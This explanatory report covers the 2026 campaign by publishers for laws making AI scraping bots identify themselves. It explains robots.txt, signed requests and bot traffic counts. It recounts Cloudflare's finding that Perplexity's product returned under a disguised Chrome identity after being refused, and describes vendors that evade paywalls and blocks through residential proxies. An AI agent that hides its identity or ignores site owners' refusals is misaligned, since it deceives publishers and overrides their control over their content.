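# The publishers' campaign for laws that make AI scraping bots identify themselves

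## How a website learns who is visiting

In 2026, news and magazine publishers in the United States and Europe began asking legislators to require bots to identify themselves when they visit websites. A bot is a program that requests web pages automatically. AI companies, and firms that sell them data, use bots for scraping, which means copying content from web pages in large quantities. Some of these bots identify themselves, but others are disguised as human readers, which the publishers want the law to forbid.

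The main American proposal is the Stealth Bot Prohibition Act, which three members of the House of Representatives introduced in late July. AdExchanger's *A New Bill Targets ‘Bad Bots’ That Scrape Websites Without Permission* credits the text to the News/Media Alliance, a trade association for more than 2,000 media brands. *Breaking the Open Web Won’t Stop the Bad Bots* (Bailey and Vartanian, 2026) reports that more than 300 media representatives went to Capitol Hill in late September to argue for the bill. A Senate bill followed on 18 November with the support of 131 organisations, according to News/Media Alliance's *Over 130 News, Content, and Tech Organizations Back AI Bot Transparency Bill* (2026). Legislators in New York and Britain took up related bills, and publishers in the European Union made their own requests.

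All of these proposals respond to the fact that a website's owner learns very little about whoever requests a page, and has to trust the visitor for much of that information.

### One request and the line it leaves

When a reader taps a headline, the browser looks up the numerical internet address (the IP address) of the newspaper's server and opens a connection. The request arrives with its own IP address, which the server uses to send the page back. This address may belong to the reader's home connection or to an intermediary that relays other people's traffic.

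The request itself is a few lines of text. One line gives the page that the visitor wants. Others, the headers, describe the visiting software, and among them is the user-agent string, in which the software names itself. The server replies with a three-digit status code (200 for success, 403 for a refusal, 404 for a missing page) and, if all goes well, with the page. It then adds a line to a log file. Here are two invented log lines, with shorter user-agent strings than real ones:

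```
203.0.113.24 - - [12/Oct/2026:09:14:07 +0000] "GET /politics/budget HTTP/1.1"
  200 48213 "-" "Mozilla/5.0 (compatible; ExampleBot/0.1; +example.com/bot)"

198.51.100.77 - - [12/Oct/2026:09:14:09 +0000] "GET /politics/budget HTTP/1.1"
  200 48213 "-" "Mozilla/5.0 (Windows NT 10.0; Win64; x64) Chrome/119.0.0.0"
```

Each begins with the visitor's IP address and the time. Then come the page, the status code, the size of the reply in bytes, a dash where the log would show which page the visitor came from, and the user-agent string. ("Mozilla/5.0" is a relic of the 1990s that nearly all browsers and many bots still send.)

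The ExampleBot line gives the owner a name and a place to read about the bot. Neither proves who sent the request, because any program can send any user-agent string, as warned in the documentation of Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for more than a fifth of web domains and sells tools for controlling bots. A scraper may use the name of a bot that the site admits. Owners usually check by comparing the request's IP address with a list that the bot's operator publishes. OpenAI, for example, publishes a separate list for each of its bots. If a request in the name of its GPTBot comes from an address on the GPTBot list, the owner can be confident about the sender, as Romm and Hufnagel explain in *To build a better Internet in the age of AI*. If it comes from any other address, the sender is probably an impostor.

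Even if a bot's name is genuine, it tells a website only who visited. The site's log records that a page was fetched, but not what happens to the copy afterwards on someone else's computers. OpenAI states that if a site allows both its search bot and its training bot, the company may use a single crawl for both purposes.

The Chrome line is much harder to interpret. It could come from someone in an office using a Windows computer, or from Browser Run, a Cloudflare service that lets customers control browsers with software. Cloudflare's *Automatic request headers* lists a Windows string with this Chrome version as the default for some of Browser Run's functions. Cloudflare also attaches headers that identify the service, but a standard log does not keep them. The version number is weak evidence of automation, since Chrome 119 dates from 2023 but many people do not update their browsers.

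Server logs hold other clues that a visitor is a scraper. According to Google, the median mobile page now has more than 60 files to load, so a real browser leaves a burst of log lines for pictures and scripts, while a crude scraper leaves only one line. But a scraper that drives a real browser leaves the same burst. An IP address in a data centre also suggests automation, but an operator can hide this by using a residential proxy, a service that relays traffic through household connections. Even if the site's owner suspects a scraper, these clues don't show who operates it, so the owner doesn't know whom to contact.

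A browser-like user-agent string doesn't prove bad faith, either. In August 2025 the programmer Simon Willison captured a request from ChatGPT's agent, which browses on a user's instructions. The request's user-agent string was that of ordinary Chrome. Only a separate header, sent with a cryptographic signature, showed where the request came from. Such signatures are a newer way for bots to prove their identity. Google's *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)* describes a trial of the same method with some of Google's own agents.

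### What robots.txt can do

Site owners have had a way to address bots since 1994, when Martijn Koster devised robots.txt, a public text file at a fixed place on the site. Koster, Illyes and colleagues, in *RFC 9309*, turned the convention into a formal internet standard in 2022. A file can be as short as this:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /
Allow: /about/
```

A crawler, meaning a bot that works through many pages, should first fetch the file and look for the group of rules addressed to that crawler by name. If two rules cover the same page, the one with the longer path applies, so GPTBot should fetch only the pages under "/about/". A crawler that finds no group with its name follows the group marked with an asterisk, if there is one. This file has no such group, so every other bot may fetch the whole site.

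To refuse a single scraper in robots.txt, a website's owner needs to know the name the scraper uses. Otherwise, the owner can only refuse bots with an asterisk, which covers every bot the owner has not exempted, including small search engines and archives. If a scraper identifies itself as the Chrome browser, the owner has no name to list.

The file does not block crawlers. If GPTBot requested the budget story despite the sample rules above, an ordinary server would send it and log the request as successful, with status code 200. Koster and colleagues write that crawlers "are requested to honor" the rules, which "are not a form of access authorization", and they recommend something like a password for owners who want to control access. The standard often uses the word "MUST", but only to define what a program has to do to conform, and conforming is voluntary. Any penalty for ignoring the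 file would have to come from other law, such as copyright or contract, and courts would decide how much weight to give the file.

The standard recommends that a crawler's user-agent string give the crawler's name and describe its purpose. This provision has attracted more interest since 2022, and publishers now want laws that require crawlers to disclose roughly the same two facts.

### The kinds of AI bot

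AI companies fetch pages for different purposes, and a publisher may welcome one and object to another. OpenAI runs a separate bot for each of its main uses. GPTBot is a training crawler, which collects material that OpenAI may use to train future models. OAI-SearchBot is a search crawler, which finds sites to show in ChatGPT's search results. If a publisher blocks it, the site can appear in ChatGPT's search answers only as a bare link. ChatGPT-User is a retrieval bot, which fetches a page when a user asks ChatGPT a question that calls for it. A publisher can therefore allow OAI-SearchBot and block GPTBot. Anthropic divides the work the same way among ClaudeBot, Claude-SearchBot and Claude-User.

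The companies disagree on whether a retrieval bot must obey a website's refusal. Anthropic promises that all three of its bots will honour robots.txt. OpenAI warns that the rules "may not apply" to ChatGPT-User, because a user starts the fetch; PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes* dates the removal of OpenAI's earlier assurance to 9 December 2025. Google's position is similar, and its user-triggered fetchers generally ignore the file. This reasoning has some merit, since a browser does not check robots.txt either when a person clicks a link. Unlike someone who clicks a link, however, a person who reads a chatbot's answer may not see the page or its advertisements.

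An AI agent browses and acts on websites on a user's instructions, so it may click through several pages or fill in a form. Google-Agent, which Google's *Changelog* records as new in March 2026, does this from Google's own machines, and its user-agent string adds "Google-Agent" to an ordinary Chrome description. An agent that drives the browser on the user's own computer can instead leave a log line with that person's IP address and browser string. The line between agents and retrieval bots is also a judgment call. *Your site, your rules*, Cloudflare's July 2026 classification by Lee and Becker, puts ChatGPT-User and browser-driving agents in one category because both act for a person who is often waiting for the result.

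Publishers have the most difficulty with mixed-use crawlers, single bots that collect pages for both a search engine and AI products. Googlebot is the most important example. Google says that Googlebot keeps its search results fresh and that the company may use crawled data several times. Romm and Hufnagel point out that Google also uses this data for AI Overviews and AI Mode, its AI-written answers to searches. A publisher that blocks Googlebot to stay out of those answers also disappears from the search results. Lee and Becker classify Applebot and BingBot as mixed-use too. They want operators to run a separate crawler for each purpose, which would also benefit a company that sells bot controls.

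Google has partly undone this bundling. A site owner can disallow Google-Extended in robots.txt to keep content out of the training of future Gemini models, and Google says this doesn't affect the site's place in Search. No bot visits under that name. PPC Land's *Cloudflare blocks opaque AI crawlers from sites that disallow training* reports a separate control for the AI-written answers, which appeared on 3 June 2026, the day Britain's competition regulator imposed conduct requirements on Google. It applies to whole domains, and control over single pages is due in March 2027. Google applies both controls after it fetches a page, so the entry in the publisher's log looks the same whether or not they are on, and the publisher has to trust Google to apply them.

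### Disclosure, permission and payment

A law about bots could require a bot to identify its operator, state what the content is for, or leave if the site refuses it. Suppose the Chrome line above came from a company gathering training text. A rule on identity would require the company to name itself in the request, and a rule on purpose would require it to add that the text was for training. The law would need a rule on obedience to stop the company from taking the budget story after reading a robots.txt file that barred its bot. A bot can also obey without identifying itself, since an anonymous bot can respect a refusal that covers all bots.

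The 2026 bills mainly concern a bot's identity and purpose. AdExchanger says the House bill would require stealth crawlers to disclose both to a website's host. Bailey and Vartanian, who oppose the bill, read it the same way but object that it would apply to anyone who accesses a site automatically, including reporters who scrape public records for an investigation. A disclosure requirement leaves site owners to grant or refuse permission, using whatever blocks or contracts they can put in place. Whether publishers get paid would still depend on a deal with the AI company or on a court's view of copyright.

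Publishers have put much effort into a law that would pay them nothing because they believe a site can charge, admit or refuse only a visitor it can recognise. A site's owner needs a bot's name to write a firewall rule against that bot or to send an invoice. An owner who blocks on suspicion will also turn away some readers. Romm and Hufnagel wrote in 2025 that site operators could not block xAI's bot because it did not identify itself at all. Amelia Binder of Axel Springer, which owns Politico and Business Insider, told AdExchanger that the bill was "a first important step" towards transparency and licensing deals. Binder also said that 25% of Politico's hosting costs goes on managing bots, an expense the company had not budgeted for.

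Disguised scrapers also weaken publishers' bargaining position with AI companies that have never used such bots. Danielle Coffey, who heads the News/Media Alliance, told AdExchanger that undisclosed scrapers are "creating a reseller market" by copying articles and then serving or selling them elsewhere without permission. An AI company that can buy the text from a reseller has less reason to buy a licence from the newspaper. The newspaper cannot identify the reseller because its log shows only a Chrome user-agent string and a residential IP address.

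## Technical defences against AI bots, 2023 to September 2026

In August 2023 OpenAI announced its crawler, GPTBot, and explained how sites could refuse it in robots.txt. Slashdot's *Can Robots.txt Files Really Stop AI Crawlers?* cites a count made that autumn by Originality.AI, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text. Of the 1,000 most popular websites, 306 refused GPTBot, 85 refused Google-Extended and 28 refused anthropic-ai. The differences may be partly because publishers had to list each bot by name and fewer had heard of the other two.

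Refusing GPTBot did not always keep articles away from OpenAI. Both OpenAI and Google have trained models on data from Common Crawl, an organisation that archives the web with a crawler called CCBot. If a newspaper refused GPTBot but not CCBot, its articles could still end up in the training data. Refusing a bot also had no effect on copies it had already made.

Robots.txt entries were still worth adding because the companies behind the best-known bots had promised to obey them. Cui, Zha and colleagues (2025) name OpenAI, Google and Anthropic among them. Refusal became common, and Cloudflare's review of 2025 found that robots.txt files shut out AI crawlers completely more often than any other bots. But as early as June 2024, TollBit, which sells publishers tools for tracking and charging bots, warned that AI agents "from multiple sources" were bypassing the file, according to Tom's Hardware's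 *Several AI companies said to be ignoring robots dot txt exclusion*.

### Blocking by network companies

A publisher that wants to block bots, rather than just ask them to stay away, can hire a network company such as Cloudflare. Cloudflare receives requests for the publisher's pages first and forwards only those it accepts to the publisher's server. It recognises a declared bot by its user-agent string and IP address, and returns a refusal instead of the page. It has to guess whether an undeclared visitor is a bot, using the behaviour of the visitor's software and patterns across the many sites it handles. If it is unsure, it may require the visitor's browser to pass a small test before the page loads. Stricter settings stop more scrapers but inconvenience more readers.

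Cloudflare has offered its customers a one-click block on AI crawlers since July 2024, according to The Decoder's *Cloudflare replaces its blanket AI bot block with granular controls*. On 1 July 2025 it announced that it would block AI crawlers by default (Cloudflare, 2025). Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear specify in *Content Independence Day, one year on* that the default covered training crawlers on new domains, and that owners could change it. Cloudflare also let customers limit the block to the parts of a site that carry advertisements. Lee and Becker later explained such a rule on the grounds that an advertisement suggests the owner meant the page for a person.

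The company offered to write robots.txt files for its customers as well. By September 2025 more than 3.8 million domains were using this service to refuse AI training, according to Cloudflare (2025). That month it added "content signals", which state what a bot may do with a page after fetching it. A site that accepts search engines but refuses training can publish these lines:

```
User-agent: *
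Content-Signal: search=yes,ai-train=no
Allow: /
```

The lines apply to every bot but, like the rest of the file, they are only a request. Blocking is stronger, but Liu, Luo and colleagues (2025), who studied both robots.txt and blocking by network companies, note that few measures are designed to resist a well-funded adversary determined to scrape a site.

### Charging for a crawl

A publisher earns nothing by refusing a bot, so in July 2025 Cloudflare also began a trial of "pay per crawl", which lets a site's owner set a price for each request. A crawler that requests a page without offering to pay receives the price and status code 402 ("Payment Required"), which the web's early designers reserved but hardly anyone had used. The crawler can then get the page by repeating the request with a header that accepts the price. Cloudflare adds up the charges, bills the crawler's operator and passes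 the money on to the site.

TollBit sells a similar service. According to its *Two governments, one message* (2026), the publisher decides which identified bots to admit free and which to block, and sends the rest to a "bot paywall" that charges for access. These bots see a separate version of the site built for automated visitors.

Both services depend on the AI company's willingness to pay. An operator that dislikes the price can leave, buy the same text from a reseller or return with a bot that hides its identity. A charge per fetch is also a poor measure of what an article is worth to an AI company. A training crawler may fetch a page once and keep the text for years. A retrieval bot's single fetch might serve one reader, or thousands if the operator stores the page. Rijo (2026) reports in *Publishers ask Congress to force AI bots to say who they are* that Cloudflare has since moved towards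 paying publishers per answer instead of per fetch.

Most of the money so far has come from negotiated licences. Weiss and colleagues count more than 50 agreements between publishers and AI companies since 2023, and credit blocking tools with giving publishers bargaining power. This is plausible, but the count starts well before Cloudflare's default block and doesn't show which deals resulted from blocking. Weiss and colleagues also concede that licensing is unlikely to replace all the referral and advertising revenue that publishers have lost.

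### Signed bots

A site that blocks or charges bots needs a reliable way to recognise them. Lists of IP addresses work badly if an operator often changes addresses or shares them with other customers of a data centre. Engineers at Cloudflare and Google drafted Web Bot Auth, a proposed standard that replaces these lists with a cryptographic signature on each request.

The bot's operator first creates a pair of keys, which are long numbers with a mathematical link between them. The operator keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key at a fixed address on its own domain. Anyone who holds the private key can compute a signature for a piece of text. Anyone with the public key can check the signature but cannot feasibly forge one. A signed request looks roughly like this invented and simplified example:

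```
GET /politics/budget HTTP/1.1
Host: news.example
User-Agent: ExampleBot/0.1
Signature-Agent: "bots.example.com"
Signature-Input: sig1=("@authority" "signature-agent");
  created=1791796447;expires=1791796507;keyid="k1";tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig1=:b3VyIGludmVudGVk...:
```

The Signature-Agent line gives the location of the public key. The next header lists what the signature covers: the domain the bot is visiting ("@authority"), the location of the key, and the times when the signature becomes valid and expires, here 60 seconds apart. The site, or Cloudflare on its behalf, fetches the key and checks the signature against these details. An impostor who copied the signature into a request to another newspaper would fail the check because the domain would be different, and after a minute the copy would fail at the first newspaper too.

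A valid signature proves only that the sender controls a key belonging to a particular domain. Anyone can register a domain and publish a key, and the sender can still lie about its purpose. Cloudflare therefore decides separately whether to list a bot as "Verified". Lee and Becker write that the operator must represent itself honestly and not abuse its access. The signature may also identify only an intermediary, such as a platform that runs bots for thousands of customers. Lee and Becker propose an extra header in which the platform names the customer, but the site then has to trust the platform to fill it in correctly.

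The method is much less useful against bots that don't sign their requests. Ordinary browsers don't sign theirs either, so a newspaper that blocked every unsigned visitor would lose nearly all its human readers. A disguised scraper can stay hidden among those readers by not signing. Some unsigned visitors also have good reasons to stay anonymous. Lee and Becker acknowledge that small sources of traffic need privacy, and that their system of trust may not extend beyond users who can accept being identifiable.

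### Cloudflare's test of Perplexity

The best-known dispute over disguised crawling began on 4 August 2025, when Corral, Singhal and two colleagues at Cloudflare published *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives*. They accused Perplexity, a company whose product answers questions from web pages, of hiding its identity when sites blocked it. Some Cloudflare customers had complained that Perplexity still reached their pages after they had refused its bots in robots.txt and blocked them with firewall rules.

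To investigate Perplexity, the Cloudflare team bought several new domains. No search engine had indexed them, and the team had not made them publicly discoverable. Each had a robots.txt file that disallowed all bots. The team then asked Perplexity questions about the sites and received detailed answers about their contents. This was good evidence that someone had fetched the pages after the team asked, because the domains were new and Perplexity could hardly have found the text in an older archive or on another website.

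Corral and colleagues report that Perplexity sent its declared bots first. When these met a block, further requests arrived with the user-agent string of Chrome on a Mac. They came from several networks and from IP addresses outside Perplexity's published ranges. The team ran the same test on ChatGPT. ChatGPT-User fetched robots.txt and stopped. It stopped again when the team removed the refusal from the file but served a block page, and no disguised requests followed. OpenAI later withdrew its assurance about this bot, so it might not stop at robots.txt if the test were repeated. Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots and began to block the disguised traffic.

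Perplexity replied that the 3 to 6 million disguised requests a day that Cloudflare had attributed to it came from BrowserBase, a company that rents out cloud browsers. It put its own use of BrowserBase at fewer than 45,000 requests a day, for specialised tasks (TechRadar, *Perplexity hits back after Cloudflare slams its online scraping tools*). It also suggested that Cloudflare had wanted "a clever publicity moment" (quoted in Daring Fireball, 2025) and complained that Cloudflare would not explain its methods.

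This reply may well cast doubt on the daily total, which outsiders cannot check. It is a weaker explanation for the results of the test on the new domains, which BrowserBase's other customers had no reason to visit. Perplexity's admitted use of BrowserBase would even fit what Cloudflare saw, since a rented browser can look like any other copy of Chrome.

Perplexity's other argument does apply to the test. According to Montti, the company said that its software fetched pages because users had asked about them, and that Cloudflare could not tell an assistant from a harmful bot. Many people outside the company agreed, reasoning that if a person may open a page in a browser, a program may open it on that person's behalf. Cloudflare's team had triggered the visits by asking questions. But a user's request explains only why Perplexity would want the page, not why a visitor just refused under one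 name would return under another, which is what Cloudflare objected to.

### Scrapers for hire

An AI company can also get articles without sending its own bot. Press Gazette's *Third party scrapers are stealing publisher content to order for AI companies* reports that Human Security, which sells bot detection, set up decoy sites and tried to make AI products scrape them. The AI companies' bots never visited the sites, but the products still got the data. Human Security concluded that the companies "most likely outsource" the scraping.

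An industry of scraping vendors sells ways around publishers' defences. TollBit's *The Data Acquisition Stack Scraping Your Site* (2026) examined nearly 40 vendors and found that they sell several services, which a customer can combine. Some services run real browsers on remote machines, so that pages load as they would for a reader. Others copy text from Google's results pages and never touch the publisher's server, where the publisher's defences are. Google put tens of thousands of hours of work into a system called SearchGuard to stop this copying, but according to TollBit, a vendor named SerpApi got around it.

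Scrapers that use residential proxies are particularly hard to stop. Proxy companies route traffic through household devices, often recruited through apps whose users may not realise they have agreed to relay it. A site can ordinarily slow a scraper by limiting how many pages one address may request, but this fails if the scraper spreads its requests over thousands of homes, with only a few from each. Blocking the addresses is also risky, because it may shut out subscribers who live there.

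TollBit tested publishers' defences by buying top-tier subscriptions to commercial scraping services and running them against 30 prominent publisher sites, some with paywalls and some without. Only three of the sites blocked every service. Some services returned the full text of paywalled articles, and TollBit reports that most retrieved complete articles from the sites without paywalls. Other results counted as successes may have been partial, since TollBit says in *Scraper Audit Tool*, its description of a product that lets publishers run a similar test with 14 services, that a "success" may contain only part of an article. TollBit also has a commercial interest in the findings, because it sells a remedy for the problem it measured.

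At the three sites that held out, the server checked for a subscription before it sent the article. Many paywalls instead send the whole article to the visitor's browser and rely on a script there to hide it, so the text has already left the publisher's server when the subscription notice appears. Other publishers could check on the server too, though this would not protect articles that they want everyone to read free.

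TollBit also tested the services against its own server, where it could read the logs. None fetched robots.txt before taking the page, and all initially presented themselves as current versions of Chrome. One reached the server from ten or more IP addresses within one second. Several falsely indicated that they had come from a Google search. In June 2026, TollBit attributed these findings to the 30 publisher sites, but the original account makes clear that they came from the company's server. They show how the services behave, but a publisher's own log might look different.

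TollBit found that advanced scraping services, which disguise their bots, charge up to $22.50 per 1,000 pages, or about two cents a page. It estimated that supplying a consumer AI product this way probably costs tens of millions of dollars a year. This might encourage publishers somewhat, because it means that AI companies already pay for articles and a licence could compete on price. But a licence covers one publisher, while a scraping service will try almost any site the customer names.

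### Cloudflare's change of course on mixed-use crawlers

Cloudflare spent much of 2026 working on the crawlers that Google, Apple and Microsoft use for both search and AI. These bots identify themselves, but publishers were afraid to block them. Weiss and colleagues report that Google supplies about 88% of referral visits to sites, and that mixed-use crawlers account for more than a third of crawler activity on Cloudflare's network. They hoped to bring that share to zero within a year.

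On 1 July 2026 Lee and Becker announced that, from 15 September, customers who had chosen to block training would also block Googlebot, Applebot and BingBot unless they opted out. The three companies that run these crawlers would have had to split them or lose access to part of the web. But the customers' sites would have disappeared from search results in the meantime, so the pressure on Google would also have harmed the publishers.

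The company began to soften its position in August. Lee's *Say it once* set out four conditions under which a mixed-use crawler could keep its access to a site that refused training. Its operator had to respect a no-training preference in robots.txt, let sites opt out of AI summaries, let owners see which of their pages were available for training, and show publicly that refusing training did not harm a site's place in ordinary search results. Crawlers that failed these conditions would stay blocked.

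The final version arrived on 15 September. Rijo (2026), in *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training*, describes four settings for training, which treat the two sorts of crawler as follows:

| Setting | Crawlers used only for training | Mixed-use crawlers of Google, Apple and Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | Admitted | Admitted |
| Disallow AI Training | Blocked | Admitted for search, with a no-training rule in robots.txt |
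| Block on pages with ads | Blocked on those pages | Blocked on those pages |
| Block | Blocked | Blocked, even for search |

Existing blocks on training switched to the second setting, so customers who did nothing stayed in search results. The plain "Block" setting became stricter because it now also applied to mixed-use crawlers.

Rijo explains the retreat with two figures. About 17% of the sites on Cloudflare use some means of blocking AI training, while fewer than 1% block search bots entirely. So at least nine in ten of the sites that block training still allow search crawlers, and the July plan would have cut most of these off from Google unless their owners noticed in time. That seems a sufficient reason to drop the plan. In exchange, Cloudflare also got what its *Have it both ways* (2026) calls a shared model with the three companies, which came with its new setting.

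The compromise relies on Google, Apple and Microsoft to honour sites' refusals of AI training, because their crawlers still collect the articles. Southern (2026) reports in *Cloudflare Lets Sites Disallow AI Training Without Blocking Googlebot* that Google and Apple honour these refusals, while Microsoft did not yet support the robots.txt rule and was aiming to do so in early 2027. Cloudflare had nonetheless labelled all three companies' crawlers "Accountable", which secures their access.

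The arrangement relies on robots.txt, but Bryan Becker, who wrote the September post, acknowledged the file's limits. In a passage that Rijo quotes, he wrote that it "cannot identify who is crawling" and cannot stop a crawler that ignores it. Cloudflare therefore does the identifying and blocking itself.

### Declared and undeclared bots

Blocking works well for bots that declare themselves. A publisher on any Cloudflare plan can now block the training crawlers of Amazon, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI with one setting and remain in Google's search results, which was much harder in 2023. Cloudflare blocks bots on a large scale, according to Search Engine Land's *Cloudflare: 416 billion AI bot requests blocked since July* (December 2025). But that total can include only the requests that Cloudflare recognised as coming from AI bots.

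A bot that passes for Chrome on a household connection avoids being blocked or charged. Detection software will catch some of these bots, but their operators can try another service when one fails. The defences therefore put honest operators at a disadvantage. Lee and Becker make a related complaint that search companies' mixed-use crawlers collect training text from sites that cannot risk blocking them. They argue that this gives newcomers without a search engine a reason to be evasive in order to catch up.

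The main exception is a server-side paywall, which requires a subscription from every visitor and so works without having to identify bots. For content outside paywalls, TollBit wants the law to require bots to identify themselves, so that operators would be liable for hiding them and sites would spend less on detection. Such a law would also help TollBit's business, because its bot paywall can charge only the bots it recognises.

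## What measurements of AI bot traffic show

According to Rijo, the publishers who lobbied Congress in September 2026 said that bots make up more than 60% of internet traffic. They also said that AI bots made over 22 billion scrapes in the first half of 2026 across the sites TollBit analysed, and that AI visits had risen from one per 200 human visits to one per 31 within a year. InPublishing's *New bill targets anonymous bots that target UK websites* reports that the News Media Association, which represents news publishers in Britain, said that bots had overtaken humans and that 99% of bot traffic was unwanted or unverifiable. Nearly all of these figures come from companies that sell defences against bots, and the companies count different things.

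### TollBit's count of AI visits

TollBit, which counts visits to publishers that use its service, recorded one AI visit per 200 human visits at the start of 2025 (0.5%) and one per 31 in the fourth quarter (3.2%). The ratio rose about sixfold. TollBit's *State of the Bots* (2025) put it at one per 50 in the second quarter, so it quadrupled within months and then grew by about 60% over the rest of the year.

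In 2025 TollBit recognised AI bots mainly by the names they declared in their user-agent strings, such as ChatGPT-User. The ratio therefore mostly reflects bots that already do at least part of what the publishers want the law to require. The later growth also came from retrieval bots, which serve chatbot users. TechRadar's *AI bot web traffic is closing in on human usage, experts warn* reports that their activity rose by around 33% between the second and fourth quarters of 2025, while training crawls fell by around 15%.

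The total of 22 billion scrapes is hard to interpret by itself, partly because it grows whenever TollBit signs up another publisher. TollBit's 2026 analysis covered 3,906 publishers, 456 of them European, according to Digiday's *European publishers are getting hit harder by AI bot scraping, report finds*. An even split would give each publisher about 31,000 scrapes a day, though a national newspaper surely gets far more than a local one.

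TollBit's customers may not be typical, either. TollBit found four times as many AI scrapes on the median European site as on the median North American one. Digiday checked this with two other companies. DataDome, which sells bot blocking, saw no consistent gap. Cloudflare saw more bot requests in North America, although bots made up a larger share of requests to European media sites. DataDome found about one AI visit for every ten human visits at some individual publishers, so one can infer little about any one newspaper from an average.

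51Degrees, a British technology company, reported a much higher figure. It analysed more than 3 billion website visits and found that AI bots' share of web sessions rose from 8% to 13% in the year to May 2026, according to MediaPost's *Chatbot Traffic Rises 60% YoY*.

### Whether bots have overtaken humans

The claim that bots have overtaken humans in web traffic became popular on 3 June 2026, when Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, announced it on X. IBM's *The web's top user?* puts the bots' share at 57.6% of requests, but Cloudflare's figure covers only requests for HTML, the file that holds a page's text and structure (Hello Partner, 2026). Bots made up 35.5% of all requests on Cloudflare's network in the third quarter of 2026, up from 30.1% a year earlier, according to TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026).

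People make up a larger share of all requests than of HTML requests, because their browsers also load the images and scripts that many scrapers skip. The HTML figure is closer to the number of pages opened, which is what publishers care about, but it is not a share of "internet traffic".

Rijo gives no source for the figure of more than 60%. The closest published match is in *Bots Surpass Human Internet Traffic for the First Time, Cloudflare CEO Says* (Rahimi, 2026), which reports that Cloudflare's figure peaked at around 62% in the week before Prince's post. If that is the source, the publishers applied a peak in the HTML count to the whole internet.

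Bots also probably took the lead before June. VPNCentral's *Bots Now Outpace Humans in Cloudflare's Web Page Traffic Data* notes that in Cloudflare's review of 2025, non-AI bots were already making more HTML requests than humans at the start of that year. Rynne Whitnah of IBM likewise said that bots, in the form of scrapers and search crawlers, had outnumbered humans "for quite a long time". Whitnah's colleague Sandi Besen pointed out that a research agent may run 20 searches for one person's question, so a rise in bot requests doesn't mean that fewer people are using the web.

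Some changes in the data come from Cloudflare reclassifying traffic. On 24 September 2026 its worldwide bot share rose by about two percentage points, and the shares for the United States, Germany and Singapore rose by similar amounts the same day. TechnologyChecker thinks Cloudflare probably changed what it classifies as automated. Anthropic's share of verified bot requests rose from under 2.6% in May to 12.7% in June, perhaps because Cloudflare had begun to recognise Claude-User as Anthropic's.

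*Bots Now Outnumber Humans Online as Chrome Becomes Their Top Disguise* (Ticong, 2026) reports that bots made up 53% of the traffic that Thales, a security company, observed in 2025. TechnologyChecker explains that security companies see more bots because they defend login pages, checkouts and similar targets, where automated abuse concentrates. The BBC's own count, given in *Web Bot Authentication Use Cases* (Needham and Craig, 2025), put bots at about 23% of requests to its main site, but the paper warned that inaccurate identification made the scale hard to assess.

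### The claim that 99% of bots are unwanted

The 99% figure comes from Fastly, which delivers web pages for its customers and sells bot management (Tobitt, 2026, *UK news industry backs law to stop deceptive AI scraping*). Fastly's *AI, Bots, and the Agentic Future of the Web* (2026) covers customers around the world in January 2026, so the figure is not specific to British sites. Fastly also found that humans made 51% of requests, so the News Media Association's statement that bots were in the majority must have come from another count, probably Cloudflare's.

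Fastly keeps a list of bots that it considers useful, such as search crawlers and monitoring tools, and classes all others as "unwanted". These include attackers and impostors, but also ordinary API clients, which are programs that fetch data from other programs. Some site owners would presumably welcome a few of these. King and Griffeth, who work at Fastly, describe the 99% more carefully in *Nearly Half the Web Isn’t Human* as "unwanted or unverifiable", and the News Media Association kept that wording.

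Fastly reports that publishers' sites received 14% more human traffic than the global average, 22% less unwanted bot traffic and 587% more wanted bot traffic. These percentages imply that about 58% of requests to publishers came from people and 37% from unwanted bots. Unwanted bots would then be roughly 85% to 90% of all bots on publishers' sites, and the proportion of bots that Fastly considers useful would be at least ten times the global proportion.

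Fastly's numbers have also changed a lot. Fastly (2025) put bots at 37% of traffic in the first quarter of 2025, with 89% of them unwanted. Another count before the 2026 report put Fastly's bot share at 29%. Changes in Fastly's customers or methods may explain some of the jump to 49%.

The main counts compare as follows:

| Counter and period | What it covers | How it recognises bots | Result | What it sells |
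|---|---|---|---|---|
| TollBit, late 2025 | Publishers that use its service | Mainly declared names | One AI visit per 31 human visits | Tools for tracking and charging bots |
| Cloudflare, June 2026 | HTML requests on its network | Verified bots and software that looks automated | About 57% bots | Web delivery and bot controls |
| Cloudflare, July to September 2026 | All requests on its network | The same | 35.5% bots | The same |
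| Fastly, January 2026 | Requests to its security customers | Published addresses, origin and behaviour | 49% bots | Web delivery and bot management |
| BBC, July 2025 | Its main website | Method not given | About 23% bots | No bot controls |

### AI bots among other bots

Bots can make up half of all traffic while AI bots remain rare, because most bots have nothing to do with AI. In Fastly's figures, about 5,100 of every 10,000 requests came from people and 4,900 from bots. Only 50 to 100 came from bots on Fastly's list, and 8% of those requests, or four to eight, came from AI bots. TollBit finds a much higher proportion of AI bots because it measures only publishers' sites, which attract them, and compares AI visits with human visits, leaving out other bots.

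The same distinction applies to the News Media Association's claim that AI bot traffic rose by 300% in 2025. Akamai (2025), another web delivery and security company, reported a rise of that size over the previous year, but AI bots still made up only about 1% of the bot traffic on its network. The association also said that traffic from AI agents had risen by almost 8,000%. That figure probably comes from Human Security, the bot-detection company that set up decoy sites. *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web* (2026) reports that agent traffic in Human Security's data grew sharply in 2025 but was still a tiny percentage of the total.

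### Bots that pass for people

The bots that the publishers most want to expose are largely missing from these counts. When a site mistakes a scraper for a reader, it counts a human visit instead of a bot visit, which distorts both sides of TollBit's ratio. Nobody knows what share of the visits TollBit counts as human come from disguised AI bots, but if it were one in 20, the true ratio in late 2025 would have been about one AI visit for every 11 or 12 human visits, instead of one per 31.

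A fall in traffic from declared bots does not necessarily mean that scraping has fallen. Scrapes by Perplexity's declared bots fell by 19% in the second quarter of 2025. TollBit suggested that the company might have switched to outside scrapers or disguised agents, but it may simply have fetched fewer pages. TollBit predicted that as disguised bots spread, sites would seem to regain human visitors, so a publisher could mistake scraping for a recovery in readership.

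There is good evidence that disguised bots exist, but no reliable measurement of how many there are. Detection software catches some of them, but its results are estimates too. Fastly says that its methods for bots without published verification data "do not offer absolute certainty". Such software can also mistake a person for a bot, which would inflate the count. TollBit's test of commercial scrapers, described earlier, showed that disguised bots can get past many publishers' defences, but did not measure how often they try.

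### Whether AI bots obey robots.txt

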